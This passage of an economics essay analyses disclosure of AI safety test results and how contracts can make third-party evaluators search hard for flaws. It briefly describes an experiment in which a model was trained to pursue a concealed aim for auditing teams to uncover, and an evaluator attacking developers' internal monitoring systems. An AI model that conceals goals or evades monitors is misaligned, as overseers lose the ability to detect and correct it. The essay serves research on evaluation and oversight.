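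This good outcome depends on four conditions. Buyers must be able to check what the seller says, and a trusted evaluator can help with that. Buyers must also know that the seller has a result and draw the right inference from silence, and disclosure must cost the seller nothing. The last three conditions often fail for AI systems.

### Where the argument fails

People may not be suspicious enough when information is withheld. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin ran a laboratory game in which one player could disclose information to another or withhold it. Players disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, according to the abstract in Public Citizen's *Study suggests consumers assume product quality may be higher than it is*. Similarly, *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) cites earlier research showing that when food labelling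 is voluntary, makers of nutritious food disclose and makers of less nutritious food often do not. The paper predicts that AI suppliers will be just as selective about which test scores they publish.

Even a suspicious customer may not know whether the developer has run a test. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would change the share price but not the firm's future earnings. One explanation is that investors cannot tell whether a silent manager is hiding a forecast or has none.

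Suppose customers believe that the developer has run the test with probability *t*, and that it will announce a pass. Silence then means either that it found a flaw or that it never tested, so the probability of a flaw is

$$P(\text{flaw}\mid\text{silence}) = \frac{0.2}{1-0.8t}$$

If *t* is 1, a customer who hears nothing can be certain that there is a flaw, and deducts 50. If *t* is 0.5, the probability of a flaw given silence is only one in three, so the customer deducts about 17. That is less than the 40 that a delay would cost, so a developer that has found a flaw now releases the model and says nothing.

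A developer that never tested also loses 17, although its model carries an expected loss of only 10 for the customer. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) write in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* that firms with bad results "ride on the coattails" of firms that have no results. An untested firm would like to prove that it lacks information, but Polinsky and Shavell assume that a private auditor cannot certify this. A state can do better because it can compel testimony under oath. Embedded evaluators fall between the two, since they are more likely than an ordinary customer to notice that a test exists.

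Silence is also hard to interpret if tests are often inconclusive. In an example from *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, a seller announces high quality and stays silent about low quality, and buyers can't tell whether a silent seller found low quality or got an inconclusive result. METR got an inconclusive result when it tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon.

Disclosure may also cost the developer something. *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* (Dye, 1986) offers a theory of selective disclosure by managers who hold some *proprietary* information, meaning information whose release could change the firm's earnings. The evidence behind a safety test can be proprietary if it shows rivals how the developer trains its models. Suppose that publishing a pass with its evidence costs 12 in lost advantage. If customers expect every developer to stay silent, they deduct 10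 from each, so a developer with a sound model saves 2 by staying silent. If customers expect sound developers to publish, a silent one loses 50, so a sound developer saves 38 by publishing. Either pattern can sustain itself, so industry custom may decide which one prevails.

A developer can better protect its trade secrets by letting a trusted evaluator publish the conclusion without the evidence. Trade secrecy therefore better explains why a developer would withhold the evidence than why it would withhold the conclusion. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) warns that companies can shield conduct that is against the public interest by claiming that disclosure would reveal trade secrets or help people game the system.

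### How a duty to disclose affects testing

Requiring developers to disclose whatever they find is meant to keep them from hiding flaws, but they may then prefer not to look. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, found that a seller will test and disclose if disclosure is voluntary, but may not if it is mandatory.

In the example, the perfect test still costs 5. If disclosure is mandatory and everyone obeys, the customer knows that a silent developer has not tested, and deducts just 10. A developer that tests spends 5 and has a 0.2 chance of needing a delay that costs 40, for a total expected cost of 13. Since this is more than the deduction of 10, the developer is better off not testing.

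Without the duty, not testing protects the developer less. If customers assumed that the developer had not tested and deducted 10, it could test for 5, announce a pass, or stay silent about a flaw and take the same deduction of 10. Its expected cost would be 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 7, so it would test. Customers would realise this and take silence as proof of a flaw. The developer would then test, publish passes and repair flawed models, at an expected cost of 13. This is 3 more than under the duty, but society avoids an expected harm of 100.

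Polinsky and Shavell study many firms, each of which can test how harmful its product is at a cost that outsiders cannot see. A firm gains more from testing when disclosure is voluntary than when it is mandatory, because it can hide a bad result and because customers are more wary of a firm that reports nothing. More firms therefore test under voluntary disclosure, and more can show that their products are safe. Fewer firms test under mandatory disclosure, but customers hear every result. Either rule can be better for society, and Polinsky and Shavell say they could not find simple conditions that determine which is.

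Under *strict liability*, a firm pays for all the harm its product causes, however careful it was. The choice of rule then makes no difference in the model, because customers who expect full compensation don't need to know the risk. This result is less reassuring for AI, since a catastrophe could cost more than a developer is worth and could injure people who never bought anything from it.

Developers can also test too much. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, concluded that people have too much incentive to acquire information when disclosure is voluntary, and that it is desirable to require sellers to disclose. Some information helps its owner strike a better bargain without making anything more valuable. A safety test has social value if someone uses the result to repair the model, but a developer that only wants a certificate to show customers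 may spend more on testing than society gains from it.

### The developer's decision in numbers

Now we leave out the customer's deduction and assume that lawsuits and lost business cost the developer a share *s* of any harm, whether or not it knew of the flaw. The developer pays the full cost of the test and any delay. Testing also gives its engineers information worth 6, whatever the result.

With no duty, the developer always tests, because it spends 5 and gains 6. If it finds a flaw, releasing the model would cost it 500*s* and delaying it would cost 40. It therefore delays only if *s* exceeds 40/500 = 0.08.

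Now suppose a contract or law requires the developer to disclose any flaw it finds and delay the release. Testing then costs 5 − 6 + 0.2 × 40 = 7 on average, while releasing the model untested costs 0.2 × 500*s* = 100*s*, so the developer tests only if *s* exceeds 0.07. If it must also test, it always learns whether the model is flawed and delays the release if it is. The table shows society's expected costs after subtracting the engineering benefit.

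| Rule | *s* below 0.07 | *s* from 0.07 to 0.08 | *s* above 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No duty | Tests, releases even if flawed: 99 | Tests, releases even if flawed: 99 | Tests, delays if flawed: 7 |
| Duty to disclose and delay | Does not test, releases: 100 | Tests, delays if flawed: 7 | Tests, delays if flawed: 7 |
| Duty to test, disclose and delay | Tests, delays if flawed: 7 | Tests, delays if flawed: 7 | Tests, delays if flawed: 7 |

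The duty to disclose and delay reduces testing, but society loses little in this example. Every developer that stops testing because of the duty would have released a flawed model anyway, so the only loss is the net engineering benefit of 1. In the narrow band between 0.07 and 0.08, society gains 92.

These results depend heavily on the engineering benefit. If the benefit is below 5, the developer tests only when it would act on the result, and the duty changes nothing. If it is above 13, the developer tests under every rule. The duty deters testing only when the benefit is between these values and *s* is low.

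They also depend on the assumption that the developer must choose between a full delay and doing nothing. Suppose that a quick patch costs 2 and halves the harm to 250. A developer with *s* = 0.05 and no duty would test and then patch a flawed model, because that costs it 2 + 12.5 = 14.5, against 25 for releasing the model unpatched. Under the duty to disclose and delay, it would not test, so it would not find any flaw to patch, and society's expected harm would rise from 50 to 100. The forced delay causes this entire increase, because the developer would still test if the duty required disclosure but allowed the patch.

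A further assumption is that the developer knows no more than anyone else before the test. According to *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* (Bar-Gill and Porat, 2017), Shavell's case for mandatory disclosure relies on the same assumption, and mandatory disclosure no longer gives the best outcome when owners start out better informed. AI developers usually do, since they have the training records and use their models internally before release.

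Under the duty to disclose and delay, a developer that privately puts the chance of a flaw at *p* tests only if its share of the harm, *s*, exceeds 0.08 − 0.002/*p*. A developer that thinks a flaw is 2% likely tests even if it bears none of the harm, while one that thinks a flaw is 50% likely tests only if its share exceeds 0.076. The duty is therefore most likely to deter testing by the developers that think a flaw is most likely. Economists call avoiding information in this way *strategic ignorance*.

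The duty also works only if someone can find out what the developer knows. Harsher enforcement can, however, reduce disclosure. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* (Dye, 2017) models a seller who owes buyers damages for withholding an estimate of an asset's value. In this model, the seller discloses less often when the damages or the chance of detection rise, probably because buyers who expect compensation will pay more to a seller who discloses nothing. The effect should be weaker for AI harms to bystanders, because they don't buy the product and their expected compensation can't raise its price.

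### What contract terms do to the incentive

A narrow scope lets a developer get good news with little risk of bad news. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2018) analyses a seller who starts out uninformed and chooses which test to take. It finds that simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate the market, and that a social planner could do better by raising the standard.

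Suppose that the 0.2 chance of a flaw is split equally between hacking and deception, and that the contract covers only hacking. After a pass, the chance of a flaw is still 0.1/0.9, or about 11%. The expected harm of release is 56, more than the loss of 40 from a delay, so a relying party would be wrong to treat the pass as permission to release. The developer has learned nothing about deception, so it has nothing to disclose about it. Even a duty to test leaves this gap if it is narrow. Polinsky and Shavell note that American rules require bicycle manufacturers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one.

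Repairs cost more when the evaluator gets access late. If the evaluator starts early enough that repairs cost 10 instead of 40, a developer with no duty repairs a flawed model once *s* exceeds 0.02 rather than 0.08. A developer with a duty to disclose and repair tests once *s* exceeds 0.01 rather than 0.07. Giving access just before launch therefore weakens the incentive both to test and to repair.

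The timing of a discovery can discourage disclosure too. *Exposure to the unexpected*, a paper on contract theory, considers a party that learns something after signing a contract but cannot prove that it didn't know before. Under mandatory disclosure, that party has a reason to keep quiet. A developer that finds a flaw halfway through an evaluation could be in this position. Dated test records that the evaluator can inspect would help protect the developer.

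Private testing before an official evaluation is useful when a developer finds and fixes a flaw, but misleading when it tries many versions and submits the one that scored highest by luck. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) documents this kind of selection on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by users' votes. The site let a few preferred companies, mainly Meta, Google and Amazon, test several versions privately and publish only the final version's score. In simulations, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. Experiments on the site also showed that submitting identical models several times could improve a ranking, so some of the gain was due to luck.

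Chatbot Arena measures what users prefer, and safety tests may be harder to pass by chance, but even a small error rate can matter when a developer can test many versions. Suppose a flawed model has a 5% chance of passing a test, and the developer can try ten equally flawed versions whose results are independent. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A false-pass rate above about 35% makes the test in the example worthless, so a test that would be good if the developer took it once can become worthless after ten private attempts. A contract can limit this by requiring the developer to report how many versions it tried and what it changed between attempts.

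METR gave the companies in its *Frontier Risk Report* the right to leave silently, which creates the uncertainty that Dye described. A developer that leaves after seeing a bad draft looks the same as one that never joined. If METR published the list of participants on the first day, a missing report would be informative, but a company that expected criticism might then refuse to join at all.

### What keeps developers looking

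Developers have reasons to test even if nobody outside will see the results. The best evidence from AI companies is for the engineering benefit. METR attacked the internal monitoring systems at Anthropic and OpenAI and found new vulnerabilities at each, and both developers let it say so publicly.

A developer can use such findings to strengthen its monitoring, whatever it tells customers. But these cases are a selected group, because outsiders hear about the exercises that developers agreed to make public and can't tell what silence about any others means. The two exercises also concerned weaknesses that engineers could work on without withdrawing a product, so they are weaker evidence that a developer would look just as hard for a flaw that could force it to cancel a launch.

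Legal liability can encourage or discourage testing, depending on how courts treat a developer's knowledge of a flaw. Suppose that, with no duty to disclose, a developer bears 5% of the harm if it did not know about a flaw and 15% if it knew and released the model anyway. If it tests and finds a flaw, it will delay release, because releasing would cost it 15% of 500, or 75. Testing therefore costs 7 on average, while not testing costs 0.05 × 500 × 0.2 = 5, so the developer does not test. If courts instead treated the failure to test as negligent and charged 15% for that too, not testing would cost 15 and the developer would test.

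There is evidence from cyber insurance that firms respond to this incentive. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports that policyholders and insurers sometimes turn to lawyers rather than safety engineers, and that firms bury forensic findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence. It argues that there is no reason why AI should be different. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that developers have a perverse incentive to suppress records of danger unless someone requires documentation and examines it. Such a requirement would reverse the incentive, and the records would let courts and the public judge how carefully the developer managed its risks.

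The clearest evidence about AI companies comes from how they treat uninvited researchers. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reviewed the policies of seven developers and found that none fully protected outside researchers acting in good faith. It reported that companies often blocked such research through their terms of service or suspended researchers who reported flaws, and attributed the lack of support to fear of exposing flaws in their products. The review predates the agreements of 2026, and a company may have other reasons to restrict attacks on its models. Still, it suggests that concern for its reputation does not always lead a developer to learn more.

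Several proposals would use a *safe harbour*, a rule that reduces or removes penalties for those who meet certain conditions. The version in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) would protect developers that find a violation through systematic auditing, disclose it promptly and correct it, with exceptions for some serious or bad-faith cases. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) proposed safe harbours modelled on environmental and financial regulation. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) thought safe harbours could help reveal risks early. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) says reporting systems may be more effective when everyone involved has an interest in reporting a risk, or when safe harbours or other incentives encourage people to report.

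A safe harbour can remove only part of the deterrent to testing. In the example with a duty to disclose and delay, suppose the developer also pays a fine of 20 whenever it reports a flaw. Testing then costs 11 on average, and the developer tests only if *s* exceeds 0.11. Waiving the fine brings the threshold back to 0.07, but a developer with a smaller share still prefers not to know, because it must still pay for the delay.

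Secrecy can also protect the public. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a test of whether users can talk models out of their safeguards, limits what it publishes because exact prompts would make misuse easier and developers might train on them, which would spoil later tests. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) warns that describing particular safeguards could expose their weaknesses. It also suggests that a developer might speed up its own work if it learned that its rivals were using more computing power for AI research.

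These dangers are plausible, but the papers contain arguments for them, not measurements from AI companies. Anthropic's claim that publishing METR's evidence would help rivals go faster is also plausible but unmeasured. Giving secrets to an evaluator also carries some risk. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key to its accounts for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information.

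The MLCommons paper recommends publishing aggregate results and giving affected organisations and authorised reviewers controlled access to the details. The workshop participants similarly favoured sharing general findings with a wide audience and detailed scenarios with trusted technical bodies. A contract with such terms could protect attack methods and training secrets while still letting the public know that a test took place, what it covered and whether the model passed.

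## How can a contract make an evaluator look hard?

Neither the developer nor the public can see how hard an evaluator looked, so they cannot easily tell whether a report of no flaw reflects a sound model or a careless search. In the worked example (all sums in millions of dollars), suppose the evaluator can choose between a thorough search, which costs it 5 and finds an existing flaw with probability 0.8, and a cursory search, which is free and finds one with probability 0.3. The false-pass rates are 0.2 and 0.7, and neither search ever fails a sound model. As before, the model has a flaw with probability 0.2, a flawed release causes harm of 500, and a delay costs 40.

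If a thorough search finds nothing, the chance of a flaw drops from 20% to about 5%, and releasing the model is best for society. The expected loss, including the cost of the search, is 31.4, compared with 40 for delaying every release. If a cursory search finds nothing, the chance of a flaw is still about 15%, which is too high to justify release. A relying party that mistakes a cursory search for a thorough one will release the model anyway, and the expected loss rises to 72.4.

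A thorough evaluator finds nothing 84% of the time and a cursory one 94%, so the two usually produce the same report. A reader who first thought them equally likely would raise the chance of a cursory search from 50% to 53% after one clean report. A track record is more informative but builds slowly. The chance of 20 clean reports in a row is 3% for a thorough evaluator and 29% for a cursory one.

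Tests of what a model can do have the same ambiguity. Anthropic's Mythos Preview did not complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on systems that run industrial equipment. UK AISI cautioned that this does not necessarily show the model is bad at such attacks, because it got stuck in parts of the exercise that involved ordinary computer systems.

### How compute, time and access change the findings

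The best measurements concern compute. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the length of hacking task, in human working time, that leading models complete 80% of the time. The estimate was roughly 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task and roughly 14 hours with 50 million. The models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget reached 10 million tokens or more. An evaluator that stopped below 10 million could have truthfully reported that the models failed those tasks.

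Extra compute does not always improve results. On a set of medical questions called HealthBench, every model's performance levelled off within its usual budget. UK AISI is therefore trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether a model's results have stopped improving. A contract could likewise require the evaluator to continue until the results stop improving.

Plotting scores against compute would make some of the evaluator's effort visible, but the curve can also flatten because the test was badly designed. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) point out that a limit on time or on the number of turns can look like the limit of the model's ability. They ran six models on five benchmarks with budgets ten to a thousand times the usual size, and let the models submit answers repeatedly. Repeated submission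 improved performance on every benchmark, but the benefit of larger budgets, feedback on answers and parallel attempts varied by benchmark. A clause that fixes the number of tokens therefore leaves the evaluator free to use them badly. McFadyen and colleagues used deliberately simple techniques, so even their scores are a lower bound on what a skilled evaluator might elicit.

The best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, lists elicitation experiments as a separate step before the evaluator writes and runs the test. A contract could budget for this step separately, so that an evaluator short of time is less tempted to skip it.

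An evaluator with more time can cover more. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio agreed with OpenAI to test GPT-6 Astra for five business days before its release and reduced the scope of its assessment, but then got only four days. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. With more time, evaluators can design tests for the particular model, find mistakes in them and run them again, which reduces both false alarms and missed dangers.

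Access determines which methods an evaluator can use. Charnock and colleagues explain that someone who can test only the public product may see a refusal where the underlying model has a dangerous ability, and that query rate limits may leave too few results for a reliable statistic. The model's written reasoning can help to distinguish a refusal from a real inability. SecureBio had access to both the version of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI planned to launch and a version that does not refuse, according to its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*.

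*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, a 2025 experiment at Anthropic by Marks and colleagues, gives more direct evidence. The researchers trained a model to pursue a concealed aim and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with the model's weights and training data found the aim, and the team that could only send it questions did not. One team without that access is too few to measure the effect of access, but the researchers knew the right answer in advance, which is not possible under an ordinary evaluation contract.

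### Four ways to pay

An evaluator that cares only about money chooses the cursory search under a flat fee, however large, because it saves 5 and loses nothing.

A bonus *B* for each verified flaw does give it a reason to work. Let *c* be the cost of a thorough search, *p* the probability of a flaw, and *h* and *l* the probabilities that a thorough and a cursory search find it. The thorough search is worthwhile if the extra chance of a bonus covers its cost:

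$$B \ge \frac{c}{p(h-l)} = \frac{5}{0.2 \times 0.5} = 50$$

The thorough evaluator then earns the bonus with probability 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, so the expected payment is 8 and the evaluator keeps 3 above its cost. The developer cannot avoid paying this 3, because a cursory evaluator would also earn 0.06 × 50 = 3 by luck. The developer could recover the money only by charging the evaluator 3 to take part, and few nonprofits could accept that.

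The third form rewards a verdict that later proves accurate. Under the fourth, a second evaluator searches the model thoroughly after every clean report, and the first evaluator loses part of its pay if the second finds a flaw. The table shows the smallest incentive that makes a thorough search worthwhile under each form, assuming the evaluator can never owe money.

| Form of pay | Incentive needed | Expected payment | Kept above cost | Expected payment if flaws are ten times rarer |
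|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | No fee is enough | – | – | – |
| Bonus per verified flaw | 50 per flaw | 8 | 3 | 8 |
| Pay for an accurate verdict | 50 if the verdict is right | 48 | 43 | 498 |
| Pay at risk in a re-check | 62.5, lost if the second evaluator finds a flaw | 60.5 | 55.5 | 623 |

If flaws are ten times rarer, the bonus must be 500. The expected payment stays at 8, because the evaluator earns the larger bonus a tenth as often. But the developer must then be able to pay 500, as much as the harm from releasing a flawed model, and the evaluator must be able to survive long periods without income. A developer that owes that much also has a strong reason to dispute the finding.

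Paying for accuracy becomes more expensive as flaws become rarer, because most of the money rewards the evaluator for being right about sound models. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves a similar result for people paid to correct an AI system's errors. If their pay depends only on the accuracy of the finished work, the expected payment needed to sustain their effort grows at least in proportion to 1/*p*, where *p* is the AI's error rate. In the example, a bonus for finding a flaw avoids this problem because the developer pays nothing when there is no flaw to find.

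None of these incentives is common in AI evaluation. OpenAI doesn't tie its assessors' payment to their results. SecureBio sometimes asks companies to cover its costs, but never accepts funding that depends on what it finds, which would rule out a bonus per flaw. Such rules keep a developer from paying for favorable findings, but they also make effort depend on the evaluator's reputation and sense of mission, which can be strong motives. An evaluator that values finding a flaw as much as a payment of 50 will search thoroughly for a flat fee. The calculations matter more for evaluators that work mainly for profit.

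### Paying for forecasts

A right-or-wrong verdict loses information because an evaluator cannot use it to show whether they think a flaw is 5% or 15% likely. Osband (1989), in *Optimal Forecasting Incentives*, studied how to pay a forecaster who must work to improve an estimate when the buyer cannot observe how much effort that takes. The contract has to encourage the forecaster both to do the research and to report the result honestly.

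A deduction that grows with the square of the error can do both. Suppose the evaluator believes that a flaw exists with probability *p* but reports *q*. Its expected deduction is

$$K\left[p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2\right]$$

where *K* sets the size of the stakes. This is smallest when *q* equals *p*, so honesty is the best policy. Research reduces the deduction further because it moves the honest forecast closer to 0 or 1. If *K* is about 62, the evaluator expects to lose 2.35 after a thorough search and 7.35 after a cursory one. The difference of 5 just pays for the search.

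The developer must still find out whether the forecast was right. An evaluator that finds a flaw can demonstrate it immediately, but a missed flaw may take years to cause harm that anyone can trace. If only half of missed flaws are ever discovered, the table's payment for a correct verdict must rise from 50 to 100, because a careless evaluator is caught only half the time. Contracts could instead ask for forecasts that can be checked soon, such as whether users will defeat a particular safeguard within three months of release. The evaluator would then focus on those questions, which may not be the ones that matter most for a catastrophe.

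### Paying on the strength of a re-check

A re-check gives an answer sooner, and it can both find flaws the first evaluator missed and give that evaluator a reason to search thoroughly. In the example, a second thorough search after every clean report costs 4.2 on average and prevents expected losses of 14.7, provided the two evaluators' mistakes are independent. If both use the same methods, they will tend to miss the same flaws, so the re-check will find fewer of them and give the first evaluator less reason to search thoroughly.

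The second evaluator's effort is hidden too. After a thorough first search finds nothing, the chance of a flaw is under 5%, so the second evaluator's bonus would have to be 210. A developer could check an evaluator's effort more cheaply by giving it a model with a planted flaw, as Marks and colleagues did, and seeing whether it finds the flaw. The evaluator must not be able to tell which models have planted flaws, and its success with them may poorly predict its skill at finding natural ones.

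Re-checks have worked together with other reforms in an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, which the next section describes.

### Exaggerated and neglected findings

A bonus for finding flaws also encourages evaluators to report flaws that don't exist. Suppose that whenever the evaluator finds nothing, it can report a harmless oddity as a serious flaw, and that the people who verify such claims accept one in ten. The evaluator now expects to earn 7.2 from a thorough search, after its cost, and 7.7 from a cursory one. The bonus of 50 no longer motivates a thorough search, because a cursory search is more likely to miss real flaws and so leaves the evaluator with more to gain from exaggerating.

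The obvious remedy is to penalize false alarms. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) does this in a formal model in which one AI system audits another during training. The auditor is rewarded for a correct catch and penalized for a false positive, and each audit reduces its payoff. In the example, a penalty of about 5.6 for each rejected claim makes exaggeration unprofitable. If flaws are ten times rarer and the bonus is 500, the penalty must be about 56.

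The same penalty also deters honest evaluators from reporting flaws they cannot prove. If a real flaw has less than a one-in-ten chance of passing verification, an evaluator that cares only about money will not report it. A contract can reduce this problem by letting evaluators report unproven concerns for neither a bonus nor a penalty.

A bonus also affects where an evaluator looks. Suppose again that the 0.2 chance of a flaw is split equally between hacking and deception, that a thorough search of either area costs 5, and that detection probabilities are unchanged. The evaluator can prove a hacking flaw by demonstrating the attack, so a bonus of 100 is enough for a thorough search. If it can prove only a quarter of the deception flaws it finds, the bonus for deception must be 400. If the contract offers 100 for either kind, the evaluator will search thoroughly for hacking but only cursorily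 for deception.

A developer can set a higher bonus for risks that are hard to prove, but it has to know in advance how hard the proof will be. For these risks, it may do better to pay for observable work, such as an agreed number of staff days and full transcripts that another expert can read.

### Why limited access lowers effort

Access and effort can reinforce each other. The bonus formula depends on the gap between what a thorough search and a cursory one would find. Many restrictions on access narrow that gap, because they withhold material that only a thorough evaluator would have used.

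Suppose a developer withholds training records, and the detection probability of a thorough search falls from 0.8 to 0.5. The cursory search never used the records, so its detection probability stays at 0.3. If the bonus remains 50, a thorough evaluator only breaks even, while a cursory one earns a net 3. The evaluator therefore switches to the cursory search, and the detection probability falls from 0.8 to 0.3. Losing the records accounts for 0.3 of that fall, and the reduced effort accounts for the other 0.2. The developer would have to raise the bonus to 125 to restore the thorough search.

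By limiting access, a developer can make an evaluator work less without changing the evaluator's fee, and the bonus the developer expects to pay falls from 8 to 3. Security rules or a late launch schedule would have the same effect, even if the developer does not intend it. A contract should therefore set access and pay together. It could raise the bonus automatically if the developer withdraws agreed access, or let the evaluator stop and say publicly that it could not complete the work.

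The developer is in a stronger position than the evaluator when they negotiate such terms. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that AI companies "have all the bargaining power". An evaluator acting alone may be able to do no more than warn its readers. SecureBio promises to disclose which versions it tested, how long it had them, and how any lack of access probably affected its judgement of the risk. Readers can then give less weight to a report that found no problems, but they still won't know what the evaluator would have found with better access.

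More access does not always lead to more effort. If the developer shares internal test results that point to many flaws, a cursory evaluator may find 0.7 of them and a thorough one 0.9. The gap is only 0.2, so a bonus of 50 again buys only the cursory search, and detection is 0.7, below the original 0.8. Good internal records are still worth sharing, because a bonus of 125 would raise detection to 0.9, but the contract has to pay for what the evaluator adds to them.

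### Forcing a clear recommendation

A contract can make an evaluator investigate more carefully by limiting what it may recommend. Szalay's *The Economics of Clear Advice and Extreme Options* (2005) considers an agent who gathers information and then chooses an action. The agent and the employer would agree on the best action if they knew the facts, but the agent has to do the work of finding them. Szalay shows that the employer may gain by forbidding moderate actions. These are the best choice for someone who knows little, so removing them leaves an uninformed agent worse off and gives the agent more reason to gather information.

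Suppose the developer can also release the model to a few vetted customers. This limited release costs 25 in lost business and reduces the harm from a flaw to 75. It is the best choice if a cursory search finds nothing, while a full release is best if a thorough search finds nothing. Suppose also that the evaluator bears some share of society's losses, perhaps through its reputation or because it cares about them. If it can recommend a limited release, it searches thoroughly only when its share exceeds 0.5, compared with about 0.37 if it must choose between full release and delay.

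For an evaluator with a share between those values, the ban reduces society's expected loss from 36.4 to 31.4. For one with a smaller share, the ban does not produce a thorough search, and the loss rises to 40 because society has given up a useful option. Real evaluators probably bear much less than a third of the loss from an AI catastrophe, so the ban looks risky as a rule about what developers may do, though it seems safer as a rule about reports. Such a rule could require an evaluator to say whether the evidence supports release, and give a probability, before recommending further study.

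### Hiring opposed advocates

Asking one evaluator to look for evidence both for and against release can also weaken its incentive to look for both. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, analyse a decision-maker who can reward investigators only according to the decision that follows, not for the evidence itself. If a single investigator finds strong evidence on both sides, the two pieces cancel and the decision stays at the default, as it would if the investigator had found nothing. An investigator who has found evidence for one side therefore has little reason to look for evidence on the other, and may even hide any that it finds.

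Dewatripont and Tirole show that hiring two investigators to argue opposite sides, and rewarding each when its side wins, can be cheaper than hiring one. Each then has a reason to search hard and can expose what the other leaves out, like the prosecutor and defence lawyer in a trial.

In AI evaluation, the developer already acts as one advocate. It has every reason to collect evidence that its model is safe enough to release, and it employs many people who can do so. Hiring an evaluator solely to attack the developer's case may therefore be more useful than asking for a balanced report. A clean result from such an evaluator would be stronger evidence, because readers would know that it had wanted to find a flaw. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports partly follow this model, since Anthropic makes the argument and METR looks for weaknesses in it, but METR receives no reward for finding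 them.

The comparison with a trial also has limits. The attacker needs nearly as much access as the developer's own staff, or the contest is one-sided. Someone other than the developer should weigh the two cases, since a developer judging its own dispute may not be persuaded by good evidence. If the buyer can verify separate findings and pay for each, as with the bonus, the original reason for using advocates mostly no longer applies.

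### Contracts that buy a second opinion

Five economists and computer scientists have recently written two papers on when a buyer should pay for a closer look. In *Clause for Concern*, by Garbuz, Procaccia and colleagues, the buyer hires a supplier whose effort it cannot see. For example, a company might buy computer code from an AI provider that could secretly use a cheaper model. The buyer first gets a rough signal for free, such as whether the code runs, and can then pay an expert for a second opinion. The contract states in advance which rough signals will lead to this inspection and how much the supplier will receive in each case. Payments can be zero but never negative.

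The cost of inspection can use up all the gain from a deal. Suppose good work costs the supplier 1 and is worth 2 to the buyer, the free signal carries no information, and an inspection costs 1. The buyer must pay 1 for the inspection and 1 to the supplier, so it gains nothing, even though the work is worth 1 more than it costs.

Garbuz and colleagues prove that a computer can find the best contract efficiently if the supplier has few levels of effort to choose from. With *n* levels, there is a best contract that inspects at most *n* − 1 kinds of signal and has at most *n* − 1 positive payments. The evaluator in the running example has two levels, thorough and cursory, so one kind of inspected report and one positive payment are enough. The bonus has this form because the buyer inspects claims of a flaw and pays only for those it confirms. With many levels of effort and no further structure,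 finding the best contract is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in reasonable time.

In the model, a buyer can always save a little more by randomly inspecting fewer reported flaws and paying more for each one it confirms, so no best contract exists. Verifying half of all reported flaws and paying 100 for each confirmed one gives the evaluator the same expected reward as verifying them all and paying 50. So does verifying one in a hundred and paying 5,000. No real buyer could afford the most extreme of these contracts, and even a slightly risk-averse evaluator would refuse them.

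Either of two restrictions solves the problem. The first is that the buyer cannot commit to a probability of inspection, so it inspects at random only if it is indifferent between inspecting and not. The second is that an inspection can reduce the supplier's pay but never raise it. In one example by Garbuz and colleagues, always inspecting after a particular signal costs the buyer 6.6 in total. Random inspection lowers this slightly, to about 6.3 under the first restriction and 6.4 under the second.

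*Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) develops the same model and tests it on benchmark data. It shows that the problem is also manageable when the two evaluations are independent and better work makes better results more likely. The buyer then has to pay for at most one signal and one inspection outcome to get the highest level of effort. Without such conditions, it is hard even to come within a constant factor of the best contract.

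One test used answers from three OpenAI models to 805 questions, and a good answer was assumed to be worth $2 to the buyer. The free signal was whether an answer exceeded 250 characters, and the costly one was a human comparison with a reference answer. Under the best contract, the buyer inspected only short answers, paid $0.47 for each good one, and paid $0.03 for long answers without inspection. This left the buyer 14% better off than the best contract without selective inspection.

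The other test used 500 programming problems. When inspection was cheap, the best contract required inspection of work that had passed every initial test. As the price rose, it instead required inspection of work that had failed every initial test, and finally it required none. These are calculations from benchmark results, and no real supplier changed its behaviour in response to the contracts.

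Both papers concern a buyer who checks a supplier. A hired evaluator is also a supplier, and its product is a report, so much of the logic carries over. A developer or regulator does not have to re-check every evaluation, and can save expensive re-checks for the reports where they would reveal most about the evaluator's effort. The approach also requires that harder work make some observable result more likely, as in the running example, where a thorough search finds more flaws.

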